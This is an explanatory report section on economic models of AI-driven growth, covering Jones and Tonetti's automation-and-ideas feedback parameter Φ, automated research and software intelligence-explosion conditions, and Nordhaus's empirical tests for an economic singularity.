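The cases so far have treated the automation schedule and the improvement of machines as separate assumptions. In practice the two are linked, because a firm automates a task once a machine does it more cheaply than a person, and better machines cost less per unit of work. Jones and Tonetti build this link into a model of the future in which ideas improve machines, better machines cause automation, and the extra output pays for more ideas. Growth in the model can become hyperbolic while people still do essential tasks, but whether it does depends on a few numbers that are hard to measure.

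### The cost rule

Suppose a worker costs $30 an hour and completes 10 units of a task, while a machine rents for $20 an hour and completes 5. The worker costs $3 a unit and the machine $4, so the firm keeps the worker. If the machine's productivity rises by a third, or the wage rises to $40, the two cost the same per unit. If either rises further, the firm automates.

In general, a firm uses capital for a task when

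machine's productivity / worker's productivity ≥ r/w,

where r is the rental price of a unit of capital and w is the wage.

Jones and Tonetti rank tasks from 0, where machines do best relative to people, to 1, where they do worst. Firms automate every task up to position b. Near the end of the ranking, machines' relative productivity at position i is proportional to (1 − i)^μ, where μ measures how steeply that productivity falls. With μ = 3.93, halving the distance to the end makes machines about 15 times less productive relative to people.

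This gives a formula for the automation rate x. When firms automate a fraction x of the remaining manual tasks, machines' relative productivity at the next task in line is lower by μ times x. Firms keep automating only if better machines or higher wages make up the difference, so

x = (machines' lead over people + growth of w/r) / μ.

On a steady growth path, the rental price of capital is constant and wages grow as fast as output per person. If machines' lead is 3.6 percentage points a year and output per person grows by 2.9% a year, x is (3.6 + 2.9)/3.93, or about 1.65% a year. That is close to the 1.7% that Jones and Tonetti measured for US private business. Better machines account for slightly more than half of this automation, and rising wages account for the rest.

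### Steady progress gives steady automation

The same curve determines capital's share of income. Automated tasks far from the end of the ranking have become very cheap, and with σ below one, people spend little on them. At σ = 0.3, an automated task twice as far from the end as the marginal one takes only 15% as much spending. Adding up the spending on all automated tasks gives a long-run capital share of

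s* = 1/(μ(1 − σ)),

which is 0.36 when μ is 3.93. It stays there because automation and better machines exert opposite and equal pressure on it.

With a constant capital share, output per person grows as fast as the labour ceiling per person, at the growth rate of H plus x/(1 − σ). Call this rate g. Substituting the formula for x gives

g = growth of H + s* × (growth of Z − growth of H + g),

and solving for g gives

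g = growth of H + s*/(1 − s*) × growth of Z.

This is the formula for an economy with σ equal to one, except that s* replaces the automated share of tasks. The weak links remain, but a power law in task difficulty makes the economy as a whole behave like a Cobb-Douglas one, as in Drozd and colleagues' model.

The formula also makes the condition for super-exponential growth stricter. When an accelerating automation schedule was assumed, steady improvement in machines was enough to keep the growth rate rising. Under the cost rule, steady improvement produces only steady automation and steady growth. For the growth rate to keep rising while the manual share shrinks along this curve, machines have to improve at an ever faster rate, and the source of that improvement has to be explained.

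### Ideas made from output

Jones and Tonetti trace all improvement at the level of tasks to a stock of ideas, Q:

machines' productivity at task i = Q^θk × f(i),

people's productivity at any manual task = Q^θl,

yearly change in Q = q × R^λ × Q^φ.

Here f(i) is the curve that falls along the ranking, q is a constant and R is research spending, a fixed share of output. The elasticities are θk and θl: 1% more ideas raises the productivity of machines by θk% and that of people by θl%. In the report's earlier notation, Q^θk is Z and Q^θl is H.

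Jones and Tonetti set λ at 1, so doubling research doubles the flow of new ideas. They set φ at −2, which makes new ideas much harder to find as the stock grows. Population grows by 1% a year, people invest 20% of output, and σ is 0.3.

Ideas initially grow by 1% a year, so θk and θl are also the starting rates, in per cent a year, at which machines and labour improve. Jones and Tonetti chose θl = 0.5 by introspection. To model AI as a continuation of past automation, they set θk to 4.13, which reproduces the 3.6-point lead of machines over labour that they estimated for private business. To model AI as a break with past automation, they set θk to 9.96, which reproduces the 9.5-point lead in computer manufacturing.

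Research uses the same kind of output as everything else, so automating production automates research too. More output allows more research, which improves machines. Better machines lead firms to automate more tasks, and output rises again.

### What happens at the hardest task

The economy's long-run outcome, among the three possible, depends on how productive machines are at the end of the ranking. If they have any productivity at the hardest task, wages will eventually rise enough to make machines cheaper than workers even there, and automation becomes complete.

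If machines cannot do the last few tasks at all, no wage is high enough to make firms automate them, and growth falls to the rate at which people improve. Under the model's equations, that rate would be about 0.2% a year, below the 0.5% that Jones and Tonetti cite, because slower output growth also slows the growth of research.

In their baseline, machines' productivity reaches zero only at the final task, so the share of tasks done manually keeps shrinking towards zero. Capital's share settles at s*, and what happens to growth depends on the feedback from output to ideas.

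### Φ, the strength of the feedback

Dividing the idea equation by Q shows that ideas grow at a rate proportional to R/Q³. To keep ideas growing by 1% a year, research must therefore grow by 3% a year. In general, research must grow (1 − φ)/λ times as fast as ideas.

In return, ideas that grow by 1% a year raise output per person by θl + s*/(1 − s*) × θk per cent a year, from the growth formula above. For private business this is

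0.5 + 0.571 × 4.13 = 2.86% a year.

Jones and Tonetti define Φ as the growth that ideas produce, divided by the growth in research that it takes to sustain them:

Φ = (λ/(1 − φ)) × (θl + s*/(1 − s*) × θk).

Private business has a Φ of 2.86/3, or 0.95. With θk at 9.96, ideas growing by 1% would raise output per person by 6.19% a year, so Φ is 6.19/3, or 2.06.

When Φ is below one, growth in output per person does not pay for enough research to sustain itself, and population growth has to make up the shortfall. Growth then settles at

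g = Φn/(1 − Φ),

where n is the growth rate of the population. If the population stopped growing, growth in output per person would eventually die out. When Φ is exactly one, a constant population can sustain constant growth, and a growing one makes the growth rate itself rise at roughly rate n, which is double-exponential growth. Above one, each round of extra output leads to a larger one, and output becomes infinite at a finite date even with a constant population.

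In Jones and Tonetti's baseline, people do some tasks until the moment output becomes infinite, when the manual share reaches zero. This is hyperbolic growth under incomplete automation. It meets both usual requirements, since machines' rate of improvement and the automation rate both rise without limit.

Φ reaches one when 0.5 + 0.571 × θk equals 3, which gives a θk of about 4.4. Small changes in how strongly ideas improve machines therefore produce very different long-run outcomes:

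| θk | Machines' lead at the start | Φ | Long-run growth of output per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 points a year | 0.55 | 1.2% a year |
| 3 | 2.5 | 0.74 | 2.8% |
| 4 | 3.5 | 0.93 | 13% |
| 4.13 (private business) | 3.6 | 0.95 | 20% |
| 4.38 | 3.9 | 1.00 | Rises without limit |
| 5 | 4.5 | 1.12 | Infinite output at a finite date |
| 9.96 (computers) | 9.5 | 2.06 | Infinite output at a finite date |

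(Jones and Tonetti round Φ before using it and get 19% for private business.)

The March 2026 text contains a misprint. It gives μ as 3.46 and s* as 0.36, but the formula for s* gives 0.41 when μ is 3.46. Setting μ to 3.93 produces both the s* of 0.36 and the printed values of Φ. The same table lists 3.93 as the value of a neighbouring parameter, so the two numbers have probably been swapped. If μ were 3.46, Φ for private business would be 1.13 and growth would explode.

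### The simulations

Jones presented slightly faster simulations in May 2026 than the March paper contains:

| | March | May |
|---|---|---|
| Private business: growth in 2050, 2075 and 2100 | 2.2%, 2.5%, 2.9% | 2.3%, 2.6%, 3.0% |
| Computers: growth in 2020, 2030 and 2040 | 4.2%, 6.1%, 9.6% | 4.7%, 7.3%, 13.0% |

In the private business calibration, growth starts at 2.0%, and income in 2075 is only about 13% higher than if growth had stayed constant. Jones and Tonetti date the 13% gain to 2060, but the growth rates they report imply about 2075. According to a summary of their February talk, which used an earlier calibration, income would take about two centuries to become infinite even if firms eventually automated every task.

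In the computer calibration, income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks stay manual forever. In the March version, income in 2040 is already 2.4 times what constant 2% growth would have produced, and in Jones's May slides it is 3.2 times.

Jones and Tonetti attribute the acceleration to the feedback between automation and ideas. For private business, though, much of the acceleration comes from an assumption in a footnote. Their historical accounts imply that general productivity, which affects all tasks alike, is falling by 0.6% a year, and they assume that this decline slowly fades to zero.

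At the start of the simulation, output grows by 3% a year, 2% per person plus 1% from population. Research grows just as fast, which is almost exactly enough to keep ideas growing at 1%. The feedback therefore doesn't speed up growth at first. Growth begins to rise only because the drag from general productivity fades, and the feedback adds to the acceleration later. If the drag vanished and ideas kept growing at 1%, output per person would eventually grow by 2.9% a year, which is more than the simulation reaches by 2075.

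### Why even the fast case takes decades

In the computer calibration, machines improve by 10% a year at first and growth is only 4.2%, although a Φ of 2.06 might lead us to expect an explosion within a few years. Capital receives about 37% of income, so the improvement in machines adds about 3.7 points to growth. Improvement in people adds 0.3 points, extra capital per person adds 0.7, and general productivity subtracts 0.6, which gives roughly the reported figure.

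Weak links keep capital's share this low. With μ unchanged, increasing σ from 0.3 to 0.5 would raise the long-run share from 36% to 51%, and each improvement in machines would then raise output by more.

The feedback also starts slowly. Total output, including the contribution of population growth, grows by 5.2% a year, and so does research. Research has to grow by 3% a year to keep ideas growing at a constant rate, so only 2.2 points are left to speed them up. The growth rate of ideas rises from 1% to about 1.02% in the first year, and at that pace it would take more than 30 years to double. The feedback gets faster over time, because faster growth in ideas means faster growth in output and research.

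Capital also takes time to accumulate. If the capital stock is worth 2.5 years' output, investment is 20% of output, and 5% of capital wears out each year, capital initially grows by only 3% a year. Ideas growing by 1% a year can eventually support 6.19% growth, but only after people have built the machines.

### How much depends on being near one

The private business result is so close to the boundary that the data cannot settle which side it is on. Jones and Tonetti give a shortcut that links Φ to the automation rate:

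Φ ≈ (people's improvement + x/(1 − σ)) / 3%.

If people improve by 0.5% a year and σ is 0.3, Φ reaches one at an automation rate of 1.75%, just above the measured 1.7%. The measured rate relies on a language model's estimates of how many tasks machines did in 1950 and 2023, which are far too imprecise to distinguish the two. If the true rate were half the measured one, Φ would be 0.57 and long-run growth would be about 1.3% a year, slower than today.

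In January, Jones and Tonetti used a σ of 0.5 and found a Φ of 1.40, which meant explosive growth. By March, their Φ had fallen to 0.95, which meant bounded growth.

However, the forecasts for the next few decades hardly changed. The January version had income 4% above trend in 2040 and 19% above it in 2060, also a slow acceleration. Near the boundary, growth accelerates so gradually that a path leading to infinite output and a path levelling off at 20% a year look much alike for a long time. The simulated growth rates for this century are therefore more trustworthy than any claim about whether Φ is above or below one.

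### Whether computers are a good guide

Φ is far above one in the computer calibration, so small measurement errors would not change the result. It is less clear whether machines in general could improve that fast, because the 9.5-point lead is for machines that do the tasks involved in manufacturing computers and electronics. Machines that care for patients or rewire old buildings may improve more slowly.

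The lead is also uncertain. Jones and Tonetti find that halving the measured automation rate in computer manufacturing cuts the lead from 9.5 points to 2.0. With the rest of the calibration unchanged, Φ would then fall to about 0.64, and growth would no longer explode.

In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, the economists Moll and Imas (2026) expect AI's capabilities to keep growing explosively but consider economic growth above 10% in the next 10 to 15 years extremely unlikely. They suggest 4–5% as a more reasonable baseline. The May simulation starts in that range but reaches 13% by 2040, so Moll and Imas would presumably reject it as a forecast.

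Bayesian Investor thinks even this simulation is too slow and expects growth of at least 30% by 2040, because robots might match a typical person at general physical work by around 2030. Many of the remaining tasks would then become automatable at about the same time instead of gradually. Bayesian Investor still expects weak links after that, but mostly in things like energy instead of human labour.

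### What nobody can observe about the last tasks

This disagreement is about the end of the ranking, where there is no direct evidence because nobody can measure how productive machines are at tasks that no machine has yet done. Jones and Tonetti choose the curve that best fits the automated share and capital's income share in 1950, 1975, 2000 and 2023. The automated share ranged from 33% to 81% in those years, and the model extends the curve over the remaining 19%.

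A slightly flatter curve would change the outcome. With θk at 4.13, Φ reaches one if capital's long-run share is 38% instead of 36%, and the share in 2023 was 42%. If μ were below about 1.4, machines would be only moderately worse at each harder task, so capital's share would tend to one and the feedback would eventually become strong enough for an explosion at any positive θk.

The curve may also change shape over time. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that in Jones and Tonetti's model a single stock of ideas raises machines' productivity by the same percentage at every task. In practice, the tasks holding back output would be the most profitable ones to work on. If researchers concentrated on them, machines would improve fastest at the tasks they now do worst, and automation could speed up without an increase in the total flow of ideas.

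Coey also suggests treating AI systems as digital workers, whose numbers grow through their own kind of investment, and letting machines help people with a task as well as replace them. Either change could ease the shortage of human labour for the last tasks. Coey admits that proposing these extensions is much easier than building a model with them.

Coey also has doubts about λ and φ, which Jones and Tonetti take from research on the past. AI could help scientists find and combine earlier results, which would raise φ, or choose better experiments, which would raise λ. In the private business calibration, raising φ from −2 to −1.86, or λ from 1 to 1.05, would bring Φ to one.

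## Where improvement in machines comes from when research is partly automated

Growth can keep accelerating while people still do essential tasks only if machines keep improving. In Jones and Tonetti's model, the improvement comes from research funded from output. In other models, it comes from experience in production, links between fields of research, or AI that does part of its own research. In all of them, the main obstacle is that ideas get harder to find.

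Jones and Tonetti use the standard equation for research:

yearly change in technology = constant × (research)^λ × (technology)^φ.

They set λ at one, but it may be lower, because researchers duplicate some of each other's work. On a steady path, technology grows r times as fast as research, where

r = λ/(1 − φ).

Jones and Tonetti's values for λ and φ make r one third. Trammell and Korinek cite a similar estimate for the whole US economy by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. They also mention a higher estimate of three fifths, which allows for a fall in researchers' average ability as more people enter the profession. For semiconductors, r may be as high as 5, and for AI software it may be above one.

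### Learning by doing

Trammell and Korinek examine a case with no separate research at all, adapted from work by the economist Robin Hanson. Firms improve their machines simply by using them, so output takes the place of research in the equation. Production is Cobb-Douglas (σ = 1), and machines do a fixed share a of the tasks:

Y = (ZK)^a × L^(1−a),

yearly change in Z = constant × Y^λ × Z^φ.

Suppose Z rises by 1%. Once saving has supplied the extra capital, output is a/(1 − a) per cent higher. The additional experience then raises Z by r times that percentage. If the result is more than 1%, each round of improvement leads to a larger one. This happens when a is above

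(1 − φ)/(1 − φ + λ),

which is the same as 1/(1 + r). With φ at −2 and λ at 1, the threshold is 3/(3 + 1), or 75%. If the population grows by 1% a year, the long-run growth rates are:

| Automated share a | Growth of Z | Growth of output |
|---|---|---|
| 35% | 0.4% a year | 1.2% a year |
| 50% | 0.5% | 1.5% |
| 70% | 1.5% | 4.5% |
| 74% | 6.5% | 19.5% |
| 75% | Rises without limit | Rises without limit |
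| Above 75% | Infinite at a finite date | Infinite at a finite date |

When exactly 75% of tasks are automated, the growth rate rises by about 1% a year, so growth is double-exponential. Above 75%, growth is hyperbolic, even though people still do up to a quarter of the tasks and automation has stopped.

The United States is well below this threshold. In a Cobb-Douglas economy, a is also capital's share of income, which has averaged 35% since 1950 and reached 42% in 2023. Jones and Tonetti's estimate that machines do 81% of tasks cannot be used for a, because capital would then have to earn 81% of income. A higher r would lower the threshold, to 50% at r = 1 and 17% at r = 5, but an r of 5 for machines in general would be extraordinarily high.

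The result also depends on σ being equal to one. If σ is below one and a fixed set of tasks stays manual, output reaches a limit set by labour. Experience then stops growing, and improvement in machines slows to zero.

Learning by doing can still help if automation continues. If firms automate 2% of the remaining tasks each year and σ is 0.3, output grows by about 2.9% a year with a constant workforce. With r at one third, the resulting experience raises Z by just under 1% a year. If the automation rate keeps rising, the growth rates of output and Z rise too. Accelerating automation would then produce the improvement in machines that it requires, as long as the capital stock was already growing. This result comes from combining learning by doing with the two ceilings on output, and how much experience improves machines is an empirical question.

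### Automating research but not production

In another case, machines take over all research but people remain essential in production. Better technology raises output, and some of that output buys more machines for research. Trammell and Korinek find that this raises long-run productivity growth from r times the population growth rate to r/(1 − r) times that rate. If r is one third and the population grows 1% a year, productivity growth rises from 0.33% to 0.5% a year. At the economy-wide estimate of r, even complete automation of research would not cause explosive growth by itself.

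Automating research could cause a large temporary surge. By one estimate, if AI software matched the human brain in ability and efficiency, the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could have run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. The stock of computing power has been doubling about every ten months. A surge of that size could also bring forward the automation of production, which would have a lasting effect.

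If people keep some essential research tasks, research also requires both automation and better machines. In an earlier version of Trammell and Korinek's survey, productivity grows at the lower of two rates, one set by researchers and one by research machines. Suppose firms automate 2% of the remaining research tasks each year, with σ at 0.3, r at one third and population growth of 1%. Researchers would then limit productivity growth to 1.3% a year, but research machines would limit it to 0.5% if they did not improve. The machines would have to improve by about 1.6% a year to raise their limit to 1.3%.

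Korinek and Suh add automated research to their model in an extension. Here research raises A, the productivity of machines and workers alike, so it lifts both ceilings on output. It also removes the 18% limit on growth described earlier. If A doubled from 0.5 to 1, their formula for consumption growth would give

(1.00 − 0.04 − 0.10)/2 = 0.43, or 43% a year.

Automated research can also help workers, because the wage that stagnated at A when machines were scarce now rises along with A.

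### Software, chips and the rest of the economy

A single value of r for the whole economy doesn't show which fields have the highest returns to research. *When Does Automating Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models three kinds of research: software, the quality of computer chips, and everything else. AI does a fraction f of the work that people would otherwise do in each field and in producing goods. How much work AI can do depends on the number and quality of chips and the software that runs on them.

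The feedback is easiest to follow for chips alone. If chip quality doubles, the same spending supplies twice as much AI work. If AI does 20% of the tasks in chip research, total research input rises by a fifth of a doubling. With r at 5, that is just enough to double chip quality again. Davidson and colleagues show that the loops add up, and that growth becomes hyperbolic if

f(goods) + r(software) × f(software) + r(chips) × f(chips) + r(general)/α × f(general) > 1,

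where α is labour's share of income. They divide the last term by α because extra output also pays for more capital, which makes general research more powerful.

They set α at 0.6, r at about 1 for software, 5 for chips and 0.32 for general research. The condition becomes

f(goods) + f(software) + 5 × f(chips) + 0.53 × f(general) > 1.

Suppose AI does 10% of tasks in goods production, 30% in software research, 10% in chip research and 20% in general research. The sum is 0.1 + 0.3 + 0.5 + 0.11 = 1.01, which is above one, so output would become infinite at a finite date.

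If AI does the same fraction of tasks in every field it operates in, the thresholds are:

| Where AI does some of the tasks | Fraction needed for hyperbolic growth |
|---|---|
| Software research only | About 100% |
| Chip research only | 20% |
| Software and chip research | 17% |
| Both, plus goods production | 14% |
| All three kinds of research, plus goods production | 13% |

With AI in all four activities, 8% automation is enough to double long-run growth, so growth responds slowly at first and then very fast.

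Davidson and colleagues call their own thresholds strikingly low. The thresholds are low in large part because they set σ to one, which assumes away weak links. At σ = 0.3, if AI were infinitely productive at 13% of the tasks in a field and people did the rest, the field's effective labour would rise by only 22%, too little to start an explosion.

The result also depends heavily on the estimate for chips. The r of 5 comes from half a century of Moore's law, the roughly steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, and transistors may be approaching their physical limits. The software estimates come from chess programs and computer vision rather than frontier AI. Davidson and colleagues therefore interpret the condition as the threshold for a temporary period of super-exponential growth.

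Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* is a qualitative account based on related work by two of the same economists. It estimates a chance of about 50% that the software loop could sustain accelerating progress by itself, compared with about 65% for better chip technology and 80% for producing more chips. The software estimate is about what one would expect if r is close to one.

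A later version, *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026), includes a simulation in which AI does all software research and 5% of the work elsewhere, and output becomes infinite within six years. It also concludes that bottlenecks do not overturn the result if the automation of tasks advances fast enough, so the speed of automation matters again, as well as its level.

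### Capability and efficiency

In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) keeps the assumption of weak links and asks whether AI research could accelerate without more computers or researchers. Tadepalli calls this self-sustaining acceleration a software-driven intelligence explosion.

In the model, AI research consists of many essential tasks, with σ below one. AI can improve in two ways:

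- Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do.
- Efficiency is the amount of work that one unit of computing does at those tasks.

Efficiency also covers quality. If an AI that already writes code for research begins to write better code, its efficiency rises but its capability does not.

Effective compute is efficiency multiplied by the stock of computing, and Tadepalli measures it in researcher-equivalents. Research output then follows the same formula as total output in the production model, with capability corresponding to b, efficiency to Z, and computing to K. The main difference is that computing is fixed, whereas people can save and build more capital.

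Take 100 human researchers, and let σ be one half to keep the arithmetic simple. Research output, again in researcher-equivalents, is:

| Share of research tasks AI can do | Compute worth 1,000 researchers | Compute worth 2,000 researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 364 | 381 |
| 80% | 962 | 1,389 |
| 90% | 1,099 | 1,980 |
| 99% | 1,100 | 2,100 |

Doubling efficiency raises research output by only 5% when AI can do half the tasks, because the tasks left to humans limit output. The increase is 91% when AI can do 99% of the tasks.

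Greater capability eventually adds little unless compute also grows. With compute worth 1,000 researchers, raising the share of tasks AI can do from 50% to 90% triples research output, but raising it from 90% to 99% adds almost nothing. Human researchers go back to some of the tasks that AI could do, as workers do in Korinek and Suh's model when machines are scarce. Output stays at 1,100, the sum of 100 human researchers and compute worth 1,000.

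Each improvement in technology takes more work than the last, so a constant amount of research cannot keep technology growing at a constant rate. AI progress therefore slows towards zero if capability rises but efficiency does not. In the production model, saving keeps some growth going even if machines do not improve. AI research with a fixed stock of computing has no such source of growth, so all of its growth has to come from efficiency.

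An explosion requires both of these ratios to exceed one:

efficiency returns = growth of efficiency / growth of research,

capability returns = rate at which the human share of tasks shrinks / ((1 − σ) × growth of research).

The growth rate of the labour ceiling on research is the numerator of the second ratio divided by 1 − σ. The lower of the two ratios determines whether progress accelerates and how strongly, just as the slower of two rates does in the economy as a whole. If both ratios are above one, AI technology becomes infinite at a finite date, although people still do some research tasks until then.

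### Are the two conditions met?

Tadepalli combines four estimates to find that efficiency at fixed tasks improves about 2.5-fold a year, while the research staff of leading laboratories has grown about 2.4-fold a year. The ratio of these growth rates in logarithms gives efficiency returns of 0.92/0.86, or 1.07. In the model, lowering this ratio by about 6% would rule out an explosion.

Capability takes more steps to estimate, because nobody has a complete list of AI research tasks. Tadepalli uses the "time horizon" published by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do the tasks that the model completes on 50% of attempts. The horizon of the best models has doubled every 131 days since 2023. To convert this into a share of tasks automated, Tadepalli estimates how research hours are divided between short and long tasks,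 and finds that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the remaining work.

Better software accounts for 46% of the horizon's growth, and more computing for the rest. If we count only the software part, the human share of AI research tasks would fall by about 69% a year, compared with Jones and Tonetti's 1.7% a year for US private business. Capability returns are 3.45 with σ at 0.61, and would still be about 1.9 if σ were 0.3.

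Tadepalli then runs 200,000 simulations, drawing each input from a range of plausible values. Efficiency returns exceed one in 56% of them, capability returns in 85%, and both in 49%. Efficiency returns are the lower of the two in 80%. Tadepalli stresses that the 49% is only the share of draws from ranges meant to span the published evidence, not the probability of an explosion.

The efficiency estimates differ too much to support a firmer conclusion. One, based on the prices of running open AI models, implies a 3.2-fold improvement each year and efficiency returns of 1.36. Another counts only gains that do not depend on the scale of training. It gives a 2.6-fold improvement over the whole period from 2012 to 2023, which would put the returns at about 0.1.

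The capability estimate is less reliable than it looks. Its key input, the spread of research hours over long tasks, comes from 15 tasks that took people more than four hours. If Tadepalli fits the same curve to all tasks longer than one hour, each doubling of the horizon automates only about 30% of the remaining work, and capability returns fall to about 1.4. METR's tasks also have clear goals and automatic scoring, unlike much real research.

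### Research tasks that still need people

*Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Benjamin Jones, 2025) builds a framework that links AI's capabilities to research outcomes and measures the "marginal returns to intelligence". (This is the Jones who wrote the earlier paper with Liu, not Charles Jones, who wrote with Tonetti.) Davidson and colleagues cite it as a quantitative study of how bottlenecks can prevent explosive growth. In their example, AI may become excellent at chip architecture and testing but still depend on people for physical experiments until robots are good enough.

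The formula for infinitely productive software shows how strong such a bottleneck could be. Suppose AI becomes infinitely productive at tasks that make up half the cost of research, researchers do not move to the other tasks, and r is one third. At σ = 0.3, research output rises by 35%, and technology eventually ends up about 10% more advanced than it would otherwise have been. At Tadepalli's σ of 0.61, research output nearly triples, and technology ends up about 44% more advanced. In both cases, technology grows no faster after this one-time gain than it did before.

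Tadepalli would accept this for a fixed set of human tasks. The reply is that the set need not stay fixed, and may be shrinking fast enough to make efficiency the tighter constraint. The conclusion in the later version of Davidson and colleagues' paper also depends on fast automation. This argument seems right in theory, but the evidence for it is much weaker, because METR's tasks cover software, machine learning, cybersecurity and reasoning. They show very little about how soon AI will run a chemistry laboratory or a chip factory, where Benjamin Jones's objection is strongest.

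Computing for experiments may be a bottleneck even in AI research. Tadepalli's model includes the computing that runs AI researchers but not the computing they need to test their ideas. In one study that Tadepalli cites, the elasticity of substitution between computing and research labour is 2.58 if all research computing counts, so one can easily replace the other. If only experiments at the scale of frontier models count, the elasticity is about zero, and more AI researchers would add little without more experiments.

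Adding researchers may also speed up progress less than the standard equation assumes. In that equation, each doubling of research speeds up progress by the same proportion, however many researchers there already are. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* calls this implausible, because extra researchers help only if they can divide the work into useful parts, do them at the same time and combine the results. Epoch AI still thinks automating research will probably produce a technological explosion, but later. Trammell and Korinek describe a more extreme case, in which some experiments have to follow one another and technology cannot grow faster than a fixed rate, no matter how many researchers there are. They add that large, closely connected AI systems might work in parallel better than separate human brains do.

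Two further obstacles have little to do with intelligence. If innovations replace each other too quickly, inventors earn profits for too short a time to justify the investment. Research may also need information that only real economic activity generates. Trammell and Korinek suggest that AI advanced quickly in recent years partly by drawing on the internet's stock of data, and that further progress may require records of what people learn at work. Research would then depend on output again, as in the learning-by-doing case, and slow economic growth could hold back even millions of virtual researchers.

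### Current figures on cost and automation

The price of AI is evidence mainly about efficiency. Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. If that whole decline came from efficiency in Tadepalli's sense, efficiency returns would be about 3, and the condition would hold by a wide margin.

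But Tadepalli notes that falling prices also reflect cheaper hardware and changes in what companies charge. Developers can also make a model cheaper to run by spending more on training, which requires extra computing. For example, they can train a small model to imitate a large one. The estimates that Tadepalli uses put the gain from better algorithms at around 3-fold a year after removing the effect of hardware. Also, a model that answers a benchmark's exam questions cheaply may not do research tasks equally cheaply.

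One indication of AI agents' capability is the share of research tasks they complete without help. OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) that for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, its agents' success rate rose from 23% in March to about 46% in October. Success rates by type of work ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

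These percentages cover only tasks that staff chose to hand over, so they don't measure the automated share of research. People presumably hand over more of the tasks they expect agents to manage. An agent that succeeds half the time also leaves people to check its work and redo the failures. A better measure would start from a full list of tasks, weighted by the time they take. According to Tadepalli, Anthropic has sorted its own research and development into 378 categories and rated how automated each one is, but it has published only totals.

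Neither kind of figure measures Z for the whole capital stock, which includes buildings, vehicles, power stations and factory equipment. Suppose AI computing earned 1% of all capital income and improved 13-fold in a year, while everything else stayed the same. The income-weighted average improvement would start at about 2.6% a year. At σ = 0.3, if AI did only the same tasks, its share of capital income would fall from 1% to less than 0.01% by the end of the year, and further gains would barely raise the average. For cheaper AI to keep raising it, AI would have to take on new tasks or help researchers improve the rest of the capital stock.

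## Easier substitution, self-reproducing machines and scarce land

Super-exponential growth has so far required both better machines and accelerating automation because people do tasks that machines cannot replace. This requirement is weaker if tasks substitute easily for one another or if machines can build more machines without human help, and stricter if production also needs a scarce resource such as land.

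### When no task is essential

If σ is above one, a large amount of one task can make up for the complete absence of another. The exponents in the aggregate formula become positive, which turns the two ceilings on output into floors. Deleting the labour term now makes the expression smaller, so

Y > ZK·b^(1/(σ−1)).

However much capital people build, each unit of it always produces at least Z·b^(1/(σ−1)). Saving can then keep capital growing forever, even if machines never improve and firms never automate another task, as long as

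sZ·b^(1/(σ−1)) > δ.

If σ is 2, Z is 0.5, machines do 81% of tasks, the saving rate is 25% and capital depreciates by 5% a year, long-run growth is about 5% a year. With the other values unchanged, a σ of 1.25 gives growth of only 0.4%, so a σ slightly above one produces little long-run growth by itself.

If Z rises at a steady rate g, long-run growth approaches g + sZ·b^(1/(σ−1)) − δ, which also rises at rate g. Growth is then double-exponential even though people still do 19% of the tasks. Capital-augmenting progress is sufficient for this, even if automation stops. It is also necessary, unless workers' own productivity accelerates. If Z is fixed, growth settles at a constant rate, which even full automation cannot raise above sZ − δ.

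Nordhaus (2015), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, built a model of this kind, in which capital consists of computers, software and other information technology, and "labour" covers every other input. In one simulation σ is 1.25, the workforce is constant and capital improves by 10% a year. Growth becomes enormous, but only after about 70 years. It takes this long because the ratio of capital's income to labour's rises by only 0.2% for each 1% that effective capital grows relative to labour. Wages grow about four fifths as fast as output, so workers become extremely rich even as their share of income shrinks towards zero.

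*Data-Driven Automation* contrasts its runaway growth with this result. Nordhaus assumes both that σ is above one and that capital improves steadily for reasons outside the model, while in the data model capital improves because the economy accumulates data.

### Nordhaus's tests

Nordhaus worked out what the US economy should look like if such an acceleration were approaching, and compared this with the record:

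| Expected sign | US record | Present? |
|---|---|---|
| Spending shifts towards goods whose prices fall fastest | It shifted slightly the other way, slowing consumption growth by 0.1 points a year at most | No |
| Productivity growth rises | It averaged 1.3% a year from 1949 to 2014, with a slight decline | No |
| Capital's share of income rises | Up nearly 0.5 points a year since 2000 | Yes |
| Capital goods get cheaper ever faster, relative to wages | 1.4% a year in 1960–1990, 0.5% in 2000–2012 | No |
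| Quality-adjusted capital rises quickly relative to output | It fell slightly relative to output | No |
| Information capital becomes a larger part of all capital | Intellectual property rose from 2.8% in 1960 to 6.4% in 2012 | Yes |
| Wage growth rises | 2.3% a year in 1960–1990, 1.5% in 2000–2013 (private business) | No |

Even the two positive results imply that the acceleration is far off. In the simulation, growth exceeds 20% a year when capital's share of income exceeds 80%, which would happen in about 2100 if the trend since 2000 continued. Information capital would take more than a century to reach a similar share of the capital stock.

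The rise in capital's share is also weak evidence for a σ above one, because automation raises it when σ is below one too.

Poor measurement could hide some productivity growth. Consumers' purchases of information technology are about 2.5% of GDP. If official statistics understated productivity growth in those products by 10 percentage points a year, which Nordhaus considers an upper bound, they would understate economy-wide productivity growth by 0.25 points. (The working paper prints 0.025, apparently a slip.) That error is large relative to average productivity growth of 1.3%, but too small to hide explosive growth. Trammell (2026) raises a more basic worry in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, arguing that technology could in principle accelerate enormously while real GDP growth barely changed. The tests based on shares of income and of the capital stock are less exposed to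 such problems.

Nordhaus published a revised version in a journal in 2021 and still concluded that the singularity was not near. Trammell and Korinek report in their 2025 revision that work in progress by one of them extends the analysis to 2025 and reaches the same conclusions.

A newer update, Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity*, follows 12 indicators. On 1 July 2026 it rated six as neutral, four as mild evidence of a transformation and two as strong evidence, and found nothing decisive overall. It rated growth in output and productivity as neutral. The two strong indicators were capital's share of income and the share of software and research in business capital.

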